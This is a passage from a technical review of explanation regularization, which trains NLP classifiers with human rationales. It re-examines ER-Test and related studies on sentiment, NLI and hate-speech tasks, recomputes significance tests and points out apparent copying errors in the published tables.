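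On contrast sets made from IMDb film reviews, the unregularized model had a consistency of 73.9%. Consistency rose to 81.5% using input×gradient with absolute error, and to 81.8% using attention with cross-entropy. Accuracy on the edited reviews alone rose from 85.1% to about 90% for both. The edits change the sentiment but keep most of the review, so these gains test shortcut use more directly than the gains on Yelp or Amazon. UNIREX again did badly. With cross-entropy, its consistency averaged 29.3%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across the three seeds, so at least one run must have gone very wrong.

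The results on the NLI contrast sets are less encouraging. With input×gradient and order loss, accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency fell from 16.8% to 16.2%. Five of the six input×gradient models gained at least eight points of accuracy on the edited pairs, but none of them gained even one point of consistency. The attention models did a little better on consistency, reaching 19.3% at best.

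Accuracy can rise without consistency if the extra correct answers fall on different pairs. Suppose a test has four originals, each with one edited version. A model that gets only the two versions of the first original right has two correct answers out of eight and a consistency of 25%. If it then also gets the second and third originals right, and the edited version of the fourth, it has five correct answers, but its consistency is still 25%. It still cannot tell the original from the edited version in any other pair, which is the ability contrast sets are meant to test.

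The NLI figures also appear to contain a mistake. For the unregularized model and five of the six input×gradient models, the accuracy on the original, unedited pairs is identical to the macro F1 on MNLI, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation. Two different measures are unlikely to match this exactly on six models, so one column probably contains figures from the other. This leaves some doubt about what the reported MNLI gain from 46.2 to 55.3 measures.

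### Functional tests

Functional tests check one ability at a time, using short texts that people generate from templates. A robustness test might put a typo into "The crew was friendly" and check that the model still classifies it as positive. ER-Test has four groups of tests: vocabulary, robustness (typos, punctuation, web addresses), logic (mainly negation) and entities (changed names, places or numbers). The measure is the failure rate, the share of wrong answers.

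Joshi and colleagues report that input×gradient lowered the average failure rate in both tasks, significantly so for every criterion except Huber loss. Attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX was worse than no ER. When an edit turned a negative text positive, the unregularized sentiment model failed 59.7% of the time, compared with 37.5% for input×gradient with absolute error and 63.3% with cross-entropy. For NLI, absolute error cut failures on negated second sentences from 50.9% to 9.8%, although the unregularized model's rate had a standard deviation of 32 points across seeds. When the edit replaced a name in the second sentence, however, all the input×gradient models with published figures failed more often than the unregularized one.

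The overall averages are hard to interpret because ER-Test rescales the failure rates in each test, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, before averaging them. In the sentiment tests, the unregularized and input×gradient models fail on about 1.5% to 1.9% of the entity items and about 26% to 35% of the logic items. After rescaling, a difference of less than half a percentage point on the entity items can count as much as a difference of nine points on the logic items. The failure rates for single tests are therefore more informative. In sentiment, they show that ER helps with some kinds of negation and not much else, though most of the failure rates were already low.

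### Is accuracy on the original data flat?

In-distribution (ID) performance is flat for sentiment but not for NLI. The NLI results contradict Joshi and colleagues' general claim that all the ER models have about the same ID performance and that none is significantly better than the unregularized model. On e-SNLI, the ER models range from 69.1 to 79.1. Five of the six input×gradient models score close to 79, against 76.2 without ER, and the standard deviations are only about one point. These five also have the largest MNLI gains in the table.

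In NLI, input×gradient improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that reduced reliance on shortcuts caused the improvement, because a model that has simply learned the task better will usually do better on both. UNIREX, by contrast, lowered e-SNLI scores and generally did not improve MNLI scores.

At 94% accuracy on SST, most of the remaining errors may be snippets that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would leave little room for any method to improve. Flat accuracy could then mean either that ER changed nothing on familiar data or that SST was too easy to show a change.

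### How much of the gain could be luck?

On Movies, the unregularized model averages 89.8, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three seeds. Every Movies average in ER-Test is consistent with a test set of 200 reviews. If the set is that size, only two sets of scores match the reported mean and standard deviation: 82, 93.5 and 94, or 83.5, 89 and 97. In either case, the best unregularized run was about as good as a typical run with ER, and one run was far worse. The attention models all average between 94.8 and 96.7, so nearly all the uncertainty about the gain comes from the three unregularized runs. All 18 ER models are compared with those same runs, so one unlucky seed there would inflate the apparent gain for every ER model.

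To judge whether a gain is larger than luck would explain, Joshi and colleagues used Welch's t-test. It divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty of that difference:

*t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)*

Here *m* is a model's average score, *s* its standard deviation and *n* its number of runs. A gain counts as significant if a difference this large in ER's favour would arise less than 5% of the time if the two models were equally good. With three runs per model, *t* must exceed a threshold between about 2.1 and 2.9, which is higher when one model's scores vary much more than the other's.

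For input×gradient with absolute error on Movies, the difference is 95.50 − 89.83 = 5.67. The standard deviations are 1.32 and 6.79, so the uncertainty in the difference is the square root of (1.32² + 6.79²)/3, which is 3.99. This gives *t* = 1.42, about half of what the test requires. The next table repeats the calculation for other results. The *t* values and thresholds do not appear in ER-Test and are calculated here from its printed averages and standard deviations.

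| Model | Test | Gain | *t* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient, absolute error | Movies | 5.7 | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| Attention, absolute error | Movies | 6.3 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Attention, absolute error | Yelp | 2.7 | 1.74 | 2.9 |
| Input×gradient, absolute error | IMDb consistency | 7.6 | 2.63 | 2.5 |
| Input×gradient, squared error | MNLI | 8.1 | 2.73 | 2.3 |
| Input×gradient, order loss | MNLI | 9.1 | 2.80 | 2.2 |
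| Input×gradient, order loss | e-SNLI (ID) | 2.9 | 3.28 | 2.2 |

None of the 54 comparisons on Amazon, Yelp and Movies reaches its significance threshold. No comparison on Movies could have, because the unregularized model's accuracy varies too much between runs. Even a model that classified every review correctly in all three runs would have *t* = 2.59, below the threshold of 2.92. On MNLI, four of the 18 comparisons pass, one of them barely, and all four use input×gradient. Some of the gains in consistency on IMDb also pass.

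These results disagree with what Joshi and colleagues report. Joshi and colleagues mark many OOD gains as significant and give input×gradient with absolute error as an example, but that model's gains are not significant here on any of the four unseen datasets (*t* between 1.4 and 1.7). They also report no significant ID gains, whereas five input×gradient models show clearly significant gains here on e-SNLI. Rounding in the printed figures is far too small to explain these differences. Either the published tests used other runs or another calculation, or some of the printed deviations are wrong.

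A gain that misses the threshold may still be real, because with three runs the test can detect only very large effects. The attention models' results also agree across six criteria and three datasets, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the comparisons are not independent, for the reason already given, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. The MNLI results that pass the threshold call for the same caution. If ER had no effect, three or four of the 72 comparisons on unseen datasets would still pass by chance, and they would tend to pass together whenever the three unregularized runs happened to be poor.

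### Fifteen runs instead of three

The obvious remedy is to run the unregularized model more times, as Ferreira and colleagues did. They trained the same kind of encoder on SST, with absolute error as the criterion and 15 seeds for each model. They report macro F1, which is close to accuracy when a test set has about as many positive as negative reviews. The table compares their results for top-layer attention with those of ER-Test, giving the score without ER first and the score with ER second.

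| Test | Joshi and colleagues, 3 runs | Gain | Ferreira and colleagues, 15 runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (ID) | 94.2 → 93.9 | −0.3 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Movies | 89.8 → 96.2 | 6.3 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 2.1 |
| Yelp | 92.1 → 94.8 | 2.7 | 94.4 → 95.1 | 0.7 |
| IMDb | 88.4 → 91.5 | 3.1 | 91.2 → 91.9 | 0.7 |
| Amazon | 90.7 → 92.2 | 1.5 | 83.9 → 84.1 | 0.2 |

In-distribution scores still stay flat while out-of-distribution scores rise, but each gain is at most a third of its former size. Input×gradient does worse, with its gain falling from 5.7 points to 0.1 on Movies and from 2.5 to 0.3 on Yelp. Attention rollout falls between the two methods on Movies, with a gain of 1.7 points.

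The two studies differ most in their Amazon tests. Ferreira and colleagues used film and television reviews, 77.5% of them positive, and their Amazon scores are lower throughout. They also converted the rationales into attention targets differently and tested on 399 Movies reviews. But the unregularized model's scores on Movies are similar in the two studies, and chance alone could produce much of the difference in gains. Given the variation Ferreira and colleagues found, the difference between two three-run averages on Movies has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the true gain is 2.1 points, about a third of such comparisons would show a loss of more than 0.8 points or a gain of more than 5.

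Another recalculation, applying Welch's formula to the 15-run figures, gives *t* = 2.43 for attention on Yelp, above the threshold of about 1.7. For attention on Movies it is 1.61, just below the threshold, and on IMDb and Amazon it is lower. Neither rollout nor input×gradient reaches the threshold on any dataset. ER scores higher in all twelve OOD comparisons, but only one difference passes the test, which is weak evidence when each of the twelve tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A study would need roughly 36 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.1 on Movies.

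### Better models or fewer bad runs?

Ferreira and colleagues looked at the individual runs and found that poor runs account for much of the average gain. They suggest that ER may help partly by making training less likely to produce a model that generalises badly. Consistent with this, the standard deviation with attention falls from 4.4 to 2.4 on Movies and from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp.

ER can raise the average just by preventing a few bad runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 13 of 15 unregularized runs score 93 on Movies and two score 80, for an average of 91.3. If ER prevents the two bad runs and changes nothing else, the average rises by 1.7 to 93, although a typical run is no better. Someone training a single model would then usually see no benefit from ER, but occasionally a large one.

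ER would still be useful if it prevented the occasional bad run, because a developer cannot easily recognise one from ID tests. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relation between a run's score on SST development data and its score on Movies, so training several models and keeping the one that scores best on SST would not reliably remove the bad ones.

Rationales might prevent bad runs by teaching the model which words to use, but anything else that makes training steadier could prevent them too. One candidate is the learning rate. Ferreira and colleagues tuned each model separately, which is fair practice, and settled on 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the unregularized model and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the one with attention guidance. The lower rate may itself make bad runs rarer. Training the unregularized model at both rates, with equally many seeds, would separate the two explanations. ER-Test avoids this problem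 because all its models used 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it has too few runs to estimate how often any model has a bad one.

### REFER and a stronger NLI model

No comparable NLI study uses 15 seeds, but there are results for REFER, a model whose classifier predicts from words that an extractor selects. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained it on e-SNLI with and without its penalties for poor explanations. One of their OOD tests, HANS, contains sentence pairs that mislead a model that relies on shared words. For instance, "The judge was helped by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge helped the lawyer", though the first sentence contains every word of the second.

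| Test | Accuracy without ER | Accuracy with ER |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (ID) | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| MNLI | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| HANS | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| MNLI contrast set, edited pairs | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| MNLI contrast set, pairs with unchanged labels | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| 50 annotated MNLI pairs | 76.0 | 78.0 |

Accuracy is slightly lower with ER on every line except the last, where it is two points higher, or one more correct answer out of 50. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini state in their abstract that REFER gives significantly better accuracy on ID and OOD data, and Ferreira and colleagues cite it among works that report improved OOD classification. The results with and without ER support neither claim. The published figures do not include the spread across runs, so the small losses may be noise too, and the safest reading is that ER made no difference to accuracy.

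The explanations did change. Word-level F1 agreement between the selected words and the human rationales rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, and from 0.20 to 0.62 on the 50 annotated MNLI pairs. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also measured how far the classifier's confidence fell when they removed the selected words, and the average fall on MNLI grew from 0.21 to 0.31. So by these measures the model selected more of the words that people mark and depended more on the words it selected, but was no more accurate on new data. That counts against the third claim of the hypothesis, that relying on marked words improves OOD accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because REFER adds several penalties at once and because removing words has the problems described earlier. A model can also select plausible words and still get the answer wrong. When REFER chose the wrong label, its selections still agreed with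 the human rationales at 0.70, compared with 0.80 when it was right.

ER-Test and REFER both train BigBird-Base on e-SNLI with the same learning rate and batch size, but their models without ER score very differently. The unregularized model in ER-Test has a macro F1 of 76.2 on e-SNLI and 46.2 on MNLI, while REFER without ER has 90.5 and 74.8. Even the best ER model in ER-Test, at 55.3 on MNLI, is almost 20 points behind the REFER model that never received a human rationale. The large NLI gains in ER-Test, which are also its only gains on unseen datasets to pass the recalculated test, therefore come from models that had learned the task poorly. Rationales may well help such a model by supplying information it failed to get from the labels. The one available comparison for a model that already reaches 90 on e-SNLI shows no gain.

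## How many human rationales are needed, and can a word list replace them?

The ER-Test models had a human rationale for every training text, which few projects could afford. Joshi and colleagues also tried three cheaper options: taking the marked words from a ready-made list, annotating only some of the texts, and annotating for a limited time. In all three experiments, they trained models on the film-review snippets of SST and tested sentiment classification on the same unseen datasets as before. The word list works about as well as annotation. The other two experiments are harder to interpret because the scores rise and fall irregularly and some of the published figures cannot be right.

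### Word lists and human annotation

A sentiment lexicon lists words and phrases, each with a positive or negative rating. Joshi and colleagues merged two lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet, into a list of about 170,000 entries after dropping 136 with conflicting ratings. A program then marked every listed word in the training texts. It found at least one in 93% of the texts, and the remaining 7% contributed only to the label loss.

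The list marks the same words regardless of context or the review's label. It would mark "love" in "I wanted to love this film" just as it would in a rave review. In a negative review that calls the plot dull and the cast superb, an annotator should mark only "dull", but the list would mark both words. The next table compares accuracy when the marked words come from annotators and when they come from the list.

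| Attribution and criterion | Source of marked words | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Labels alone | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Input×gradient, absolute error | Annotation | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| | Word list | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Input×gradient, Huber loss | Annotation | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| | Word list | 91.1 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Attention, absolute error | Annotation | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
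| | Word list | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| Attention, Huber loss | Annotation | 91.9 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| | Word list | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Over these twelve comparisons the word list averages 0.1 points higher, so on unseen datasets the two sources are practically equal.

The word list appears to do better on the IMDb contrast sets. With absolute error, its consistency is 83.5% for both attribution methods, compared with about 81.4% for annotation. But these figures are suspect. The two models with absolute error have identical consistency, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation, and the two attention models have identical accuracy on the edited reviews. Two of the four rows are also arithmetically impossible if each review has one edited version. Attention with Huber loss supposedly classifies 91.1% of the originals and 91.9% of the edited reviews correctly. Those error rates add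 up to 17%, so the model must classify both reviews correctly in at least 83% of pairs, yet the printed consistency is 79.6%. Input×gradient with Huber loss has the same problem. Someone probably copied cells between rows, so the experiment needs to be rerun to check whether the apparent advantage on contrast sets is real.

Joshi and colleagues found the word list weaker than human annotation on functional tests. Only one of the word-list models, attention with absolute error, had a lower average failure rate than the unregularized model, while three of the annotation models did. These averages use the rescaling criticised earlier. The unscaled rates for input×gradient are more even, with the word list failing more often than annotation in 19 of 34 comparisons. With Huber loss, the word list cuts failures on texts edited from negative to positive from 59% to 32%. Such differences mean little,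 however, because ER-Test prints two sets of failure rates for the same setup, input×gradient with absolute error and human annotation, and they give 27% and 55% on sentences with added softening words.

If the near-tie on unseen datasets is real, the rationales help mainly by showing the model which words generally express sentiment, and little by showing which of those words decided a particular label. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that a lexicon covers sentiment in general, whereas annotations of SST partly reflect how people write about films, which would matter less for restaurant reviews.

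A simpler possible explanation, though, is that the SST rationales already resemble a lexicon, since they come from sentiment ratings of individual phrases. The experiment would then have compared two similar sets of words. The exact words may also hardly matter, but testing that requires a comparison with random words rather than with another sensible source.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give a reason a crude list might be good enough. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. When they showed the model only the words that annotators had marked, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated this gain, but adding as many irrelevant words as there were marked ones did much less harm. A list of 170,000 entries probably errs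 mostly by marking too much, which on this evidence does less harm than marking too little. They also point out that sentiment is often spread across a text, so a sentiment rationale is likely to contain redundant evidence, and a list that misses one relevant word will often catch another.

The parallel with ER is loose because the model in this experiment had no access to unmarked words, whereas an ER classifier does. The pattern also had an exception on e-SNLI, where extra words did more damage than missing ones once Carton and colleagues had also trained the model on rationale-only inputs.

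Word lists also work better for sentiment classification than for natural language inference. "Dull" is negative in most reviews, but in inference a word's importance depends on the other sentence. "Asleep" matters when the other sentence says that the same man is jogging, and a fixed list can't capture that dependence.

### Annotating only some of the texts

For tasks without a suitable list, one could annotate a fraction of the training texts and train on labels alone for the rest. Joshi and colleagues tried this with input×gradient and absolute error, using rationales for 5%, 15% or 50% of SST, which is roughly 350, 1,040 or 3,460 snippets. They compared five rules for choosing the snippets, four of which depend on an unregularized model that they had already trained:

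- Random selection.
- Lowest confidence: the texts for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability.
- Highest confidence: the texts for which it gives the correct label the highest probability.
- Lowest importance scores: the texts whose top-scoring words have the lowest average attribution, so that no word stands out.
- Highest importance scores: the texts whose top-scoring words have the highest average attribution.

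The table gives accuracy on Movies, with the standard deviation in brackets. For comparison, the unregularized model scores 89.8 (6.8), and the model with all the rationales scores 95.5 (1.3).

| Selection rule | 5% annotated | 15% annotated | 50% annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4 (2.5) | 86.2 (2.9) | 89.8 (5.7) |
| Lowest confidence | 93.2 (1.3) | 83.7 (14.0) | 76.7 (19.1) |
| Highest confidence | 91.3 (3.1) | 91.3 (5.1) | 91.0 (6.5) |
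| Lowest importance scores | 96.5 (1.5) | 95.3 (1.3) | 93.5 (0.9) |
| Highest importance scores | 92.0 (4.6) | 93.5 (3.1) | 93.7 (1.9) |

Accuracy rises with each increase in the number of rationales under only one of the five rules, which is not what we would expect if each rationale added a little information. Under the other four, the model with 350 rationales beats the one with 3,460, though by only 0.3 points under the highest-confidence rule. The highest score, 96.5, comes from the smallest number of rationales.

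The worst score probably comes from one failed run. An average of 76.7 with a deviation of 19.1 would fit two runs at about 88 and one at about 55, little better than guessing. The same model's Amazon and Yelp figures fit this pattern too. The fully annotated model was also given the rationales for low-confidence texts and scored 95.5, so those rationales alone probably don't explain the low score, though such texts may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which could make their rationales misleading. A developer would at least have noticed the problem, because accuracy on SST itself fell to 87.1.

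The drop under random selection, from 92.4 at 5% to 86.2 at 15%, is harder to attribute to chance. Treating each average as three runs gives *t* = 2.8, against a threshold of about 2.1. The averages in this row fit nine runs of 200 reviews each, presumably three seeds for each of three random subsets, so the evidence may be stronger than that. Accuracy also falls on Amazon and Yelp. However, this is one of the largest drops in the table, and testing a difference because it looks large overstates its significance. The 86.2 is also below the unregularized model's 89.8, but that model varies so much between runs that the difference is not significant (Welch's *t* is about 0.9).

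Joshi and colleagues find it counterintuitive that annotating 5% of the texts often works better than annotating 15% or 50%. They conclude that importance scores alone are not a good enough way to choose which texts to annotate. This cannot explain a drop in performance when texts are chosen at random, because random selection doesn't use the scores.

The way the training batches were built may be part of the explanation. With 5% of texts annotated, an ordinary batch of 32 would contain one or two rationales, and the explanation loss would have little effect. At least a third of each batch was therefore reserved for texts with rationales. An annotated text appeared about ten times as often as an unannotated one at 5%, about three times as often at 15%, and no more often at 50%. Because the label loss also applies to these repeated texts, changing the budget changed how often the model trained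 on each text's label, as well as the number of rationales. Separating the two effects would require repeating the same texts equally often without their rationales.

The same problem affects the most attractive result, the 96.5 from choosing texts with the lowest importance scores. The rule makes sense, since a rationale should add most where the model has not settled on any particular word. It also has the highest average on all three unseen datasets at both 5% and 15%, though the 15% selection includes the 5% selection. But the gain over the unregularized model on Movies gives *t* = 1.7, well below the threshold of about 2.8, and the gain could come from repeating those texts. A developer using in-distribution data would not have chosen this rule either, because at 5% its accuracy on SST development data was 92.6, a point below random selection. Picking the rule with the best development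 score at each budget would have given 92.4, 93.5 and 91.0 on Movies.

On the contrast sets, annotating only the 5% of examples with the lowest importance scores gives a consistency of 81.6%, the same as annotating all of them. When the examples are chosen at random, consistency is 76.1% with 5% annotated and 72.6% with 50% annotated, compared with 73.9% for the unregularized model. On the functional tests, Joshi and colleagues report that only full annotation beats the unregularized model on average.

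### Are some rationales better than others?

Carton and colleagues found that some human rationales are much more useful than others, so choosing texts well would help. On MultiRC, BERT answered 74% of the examples correctly from the human rationale alone. It answered about a quarter of the other 26% correctly only when given the full text, because the annotator had left out something the model needed.

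They then tried to use this in training select-predict pipelines, which choose words first and predict from those. One version filtered the rationales, learning only from those that led the predictor to the correct label. The best models with the filter were less accurate than the best without it: 71.0% against 71.2% on MultiRC, 90.6% against 91.5% on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and 88.8% against 90.1% on e-SNLI. The filtered models even matched the useful rationales less closely than the unfiltered models did, possibly because they had fewer rationales to learn from.

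Changing how the model used the rationales worked better. Ordinary supervision, which treats every marked word and every rationale as equally valuable, scored 67.0% on MultiRC, slightly below plain BERT's 68.1%. The best version scored 71.2%. It gave more weight to errors on marked words, selected whole sentences, and tagged the unselected words as unimportant without hiding them. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and a non-significant 0.4 on e-SNLI. These gains are somewhat overstated, since each is the best of 36 or 72 variants, and all the tests are in-distribution. None of the three tasks is sentiment analysis. Still, two quite different attempts to pick out the best rationales have produced either no gain or an unreliable one.

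### Half an hour of rationales or a day of labels?

Rationales are worth collecting only if they improve the model more than the extra labels annotators could produce in the same time. Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers annotating 200 SST snippets, with three workers per snippet. On average, a label took 141 seconds, a rationale for a snippet with a known label took 110 seconds, and both together took 263 seconds. Collecting both at once therefore saved no time over collecting them separately. It took almost twice as long as labelling alone, much as Zaidan and colleagues had found with film reviews.

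These times look too long. The two minutes and twenty seconds for deciding whether a text of about twenty words is positive or negative may include reading instructions or taking breaks. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 cents per label and promised at least $16 an hour, so they must have expected a label to take less than a minute. At that speed, 24 hours of labeling would produce about 1,500 labels, compared with 615 at their estimated speed.

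They started from 1,000 labelled snippets and used the measured annotation times to work out how many annotations would fit in each time budget. Their best-known conclusion is that 30 minutes of annotating rationales, enough for 16 of them, gives about the same performance as 24 hours of annotating labels, or labels and rationales together. They cite a chart of accuracy on the unseen datasets for this claim, but they also give figures for the IMDb contrast sets and the SST development data.

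| Extra annotation | Number of texts | IMDb consistency (deviation) | SST development accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 (6.8) | 91.0 |
| Rationales, 30 minutes | 16 | 72.2 (4.4) | 91.2 |
| Rationales, 24 hours | 783 | 73.4 (5.4) | 91.2 |
| Labels, 24 hours | 615 | 71.6 (8.8) | 92.4 |
| Both, 24 hours | 328 | 70.7 (11.9) | 92.0 |
| Labels, 48 hours | 1,229 | 77.1 (1.5) | 92.7 |
| Both, 48 hours | 657 | 78.7 (1.1) | 92.4 |

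On the contrast sets, 16 rationales, 615 labels and no extra annotation all give similar scores. With up to 24 hours of annotation, all the scores lie within three points of each other, with deviations of four to twelve points, so the match between rationales and labels is not evidence that rationales are efficient. On familiar data, a day of labeling adds 1.4 points, while a day of collecting rationales adds 0.2. After 48 hours, labels also score higher on the contrast sets. Joshi and colleagues accept that labels are better for large budgets and recommend rationales for small ones, but these figures show no clear benefit from either at small budgets.

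The table leaves out 48 hours of rationales because the published row is a copy of the 24-hour row. The two rows match to the second decimal on all three contrast-set figures, development accuracy and all 17 functional tests. The experiment also could not have taken place as described, because 48 hours would supposedly produce 1,556 rationales, but the rationales were for the 1,000 snippets in the starting set.

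Another column has a similar fault. Joshi and colleagues report that 30 minutes of labeling, which covered 13 new texts, gave by far the lowest failure rate of any label budget on the functional tests. But the 17 figures behind this result are identical to those printed elsewhere for the model trained on all of SST with full rationales.

### Where rationales save labels

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compare rationales and labels more cleanly in *Evaluating Explanations*, though only on in-distribution data. They fine-tuned BERT on the film-review dataset from Zaidan and colleagues and used KL divergence to pull top-layer attention towards the words marked as rationales.

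| Training reviews | Labels alone | With rationales | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 6.0 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 2.9 |

With rationales, 600 reviews gave about the same accuracy as 1,200 reviews without them, so adding a rationale helped about as much as labelling one more review. Since marking both the label and the rationale takes roughly twice as long as labelling alone, the two approaches give about the same accuracy for the same annotation time. Rationales are more useful when the labels already exist or when there are no more texts to label, as with a rare kind of document. Similarly, in the 48-hour rows of the ER-Test experiment, 657 texts with both annotations did about as well on the contrast sets as 1,229 with labels alone.

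Pruthi and colleagues also randomly unmarked a growing share of the marked words, and accuracy fell as that share grew (correlation −0.72). The marks therefore carried useful information, but we can't tell from this whether marking the wrong words would have been worse, because unmarking words also weakens the guidance.

The gain also shrank in another of their experiments, on question answering, where a trained model supplied the explanations instead of people. Their strongest method added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 9.2 with 1,000, 2.9 with 4,000 and only 0.6 with 16,000. The decline is less regular with human explanations, where attention guidance of the kind they used for film reviews added 2.3 points with 500 questions and 3.6 with 2,500.

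This could explain why accuracy on SST stays flat in ER-Test, where the models had almost 7,000 labelled snippets. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, however, since 783 rationales added only 0.2 points on SST development data to a model that had 1,000 labels and was already 91% accurate. Text length may matter as well. Only a few words in a twenty-word snippet could justify its label, compared with hundreds in a full review, so a rationale adds more information to a review. If so, the easiest rationales to collect, those for short texts, would also be the least useful on familiar data.

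## Do the gains hold for other tasks?

Outside sentiment classification, the results depend on the task. In natural language inference (NLI), the gains are real but small. In hate speech detection, the most useful guidance may be a list of words to ignore. ER more than halved one kind of mistake in one hate speech experiment, but it has not reliably improved classifiers on new collections of posts.

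### Natural language inference

ER-Test's large NLI gains came from models that had learned the task poorly, while REFER, which had learned it well, gained nothing. A larger experiment had a result between these two. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds human explanations, and ran each version with 25 random seeds.

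The explanations in e-SNLI take two forms, highlighted words and a written sentence. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the written explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues mark every word of the pair that also appears in the explanation, except common words such as "a" and "is". In this example, they mark "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog". The four marked words are weighted equally, so each gets a target of 0.25. If the annotator had highlighted only "swims" and "sleeping", the highlights would give each of them 0.5. The final target is the average of the two versions, so "swims" and "sleeping" would get 0.375 and each "dog" 0.125. When an annotator highlights words only in the second sentence, the researchers use the written explanation alone so that the target always covers both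 sentences.

The explanation loss compares these targets with the attention that the classification token pays to each word in the top layer:

*L = L_task + (λ/H) · Σ_h Σ_t (a_ht − d_t)²*

Here *a_ht* is the attention to token *t* in head *h*, *d_t* is the target, and *H* is the number of supervised heads. The formula sums the squared differences over the tokens instead of averaging them, which avoids much of the shrinkage that makes an averaged loss negligible. For a 20-token pair with four marked words and evenly spread attention, the sum is 0.2, while the average would be 0.01. The best λ for BERT was 1.

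BERT's top layer has twelve attention heads. Stacey and colleagues supervised each head separately, ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy, and then tried supervising the top 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising the top three worked best. Stacey and colleagues suggest that heads have different functions, so forcing them all to attend to the same words can do harm.

The next table gives average accuracy. SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that a model shown only the second sentence gets wrong. ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool models. HANS, also used to test REFER, is a set of misleading pairs with shared words. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of the unregularized model's errors that ER removed.

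| Test | Labels alone | With ER | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 89.77 | 90.17 | 0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 0.79 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, matched set | 72.28 | 73.19 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched set | 72.52 | 73.36 | 0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | −0.6% |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI remain significant after correcting for tests on seven datasets, but the gain on HANS does not. Both models do slightly worse on ANLI than random guessing among three labels, so the ANLI results provide little evidence about ER.

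ER removes a similar share of the unregularized model's errors on every dataset except ANLI. In points, the gain on MNLI is about twice the gain on SNLI, which seems to fit what ER's supporters expect, but the unregularized model also makes almost three times as many errors on MNLI. If ER worked mainly by discouraging cues that hold only in SNLI, it should remove a larger share of the errors on MNLI than on SNLI. The result looks more like a small general improvement in how well the model does the task. Accuracy still drops by almost 17 points between SNLI and MNLI with ER, compared with just over 17 without it.

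The improvement depends on the explanations. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. The control scored 89.50% on SNLI and about 71.4% on MNLI, worse than training on labels alone. In the unregularized model, the first sentence and the marker after it received 23% of the classification token's attention. Supervising all twelve heads raised this to 51%, and Stacey and colleagues suggest that the extra attention to the first sentence may explain the improvement on SNLI-hard. But shuffling within each sentence leaves the first sentence's share of the target unchanged, so it must also matter which words receive the attention, unless attention to the wrong words did enough damage to hide the benefit of a larger share.

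How the training uses the explanations also matters. Stacey and colleagues adapted the method of Pruthi and colleagues, which supervises the average attention over all heads. The adapted method gained only 0.22 points on SNLI but 0.87 on MNLI, where it matched their own method. They also rebuilt LIREx, a pipeline of four models that writes explanations and then predicts from them. It gained 1.02 points on SNLI but lost 0.85 on MNLI. Training with human explanations can therefore improve a model on familiar data while making it worse on unfamiliar data.

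The gain was smaller for DeBERTa, a later and stronger encoder that handles the content and position of words separately. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%. Stacey and colleagues call this increase significant, but it is only one more correct answer per thousand pairs, and they give no OOD scores for DeBERTa.

### Telling a classifier to ignore group names

In NLI, models can often guess the label from the second sentence alone, but no short list of words covers that shortcut. The shortcut is easier to name in hate speech and toxicity detection, where words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" often appear in abusive posts, so classifiers learn to treat them as signs of abuse. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019), a classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%.

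They addressed this with an explanation loss that pushes the attributions of a list of identity terms towards zero and leaves all other words unconstrained. The guidance is therefore less like a human rationale than like that of Ross and colleagues, who penalised features known to be irrelevant.

The attribution method is integrated gradients, which avoids the small gradients of a confident classifier by starting from a neutral input *x′*, about which the classifier is uncertain, and moving in a straight line to the real input *x*. It adds up the gradients along the way:

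*IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα*

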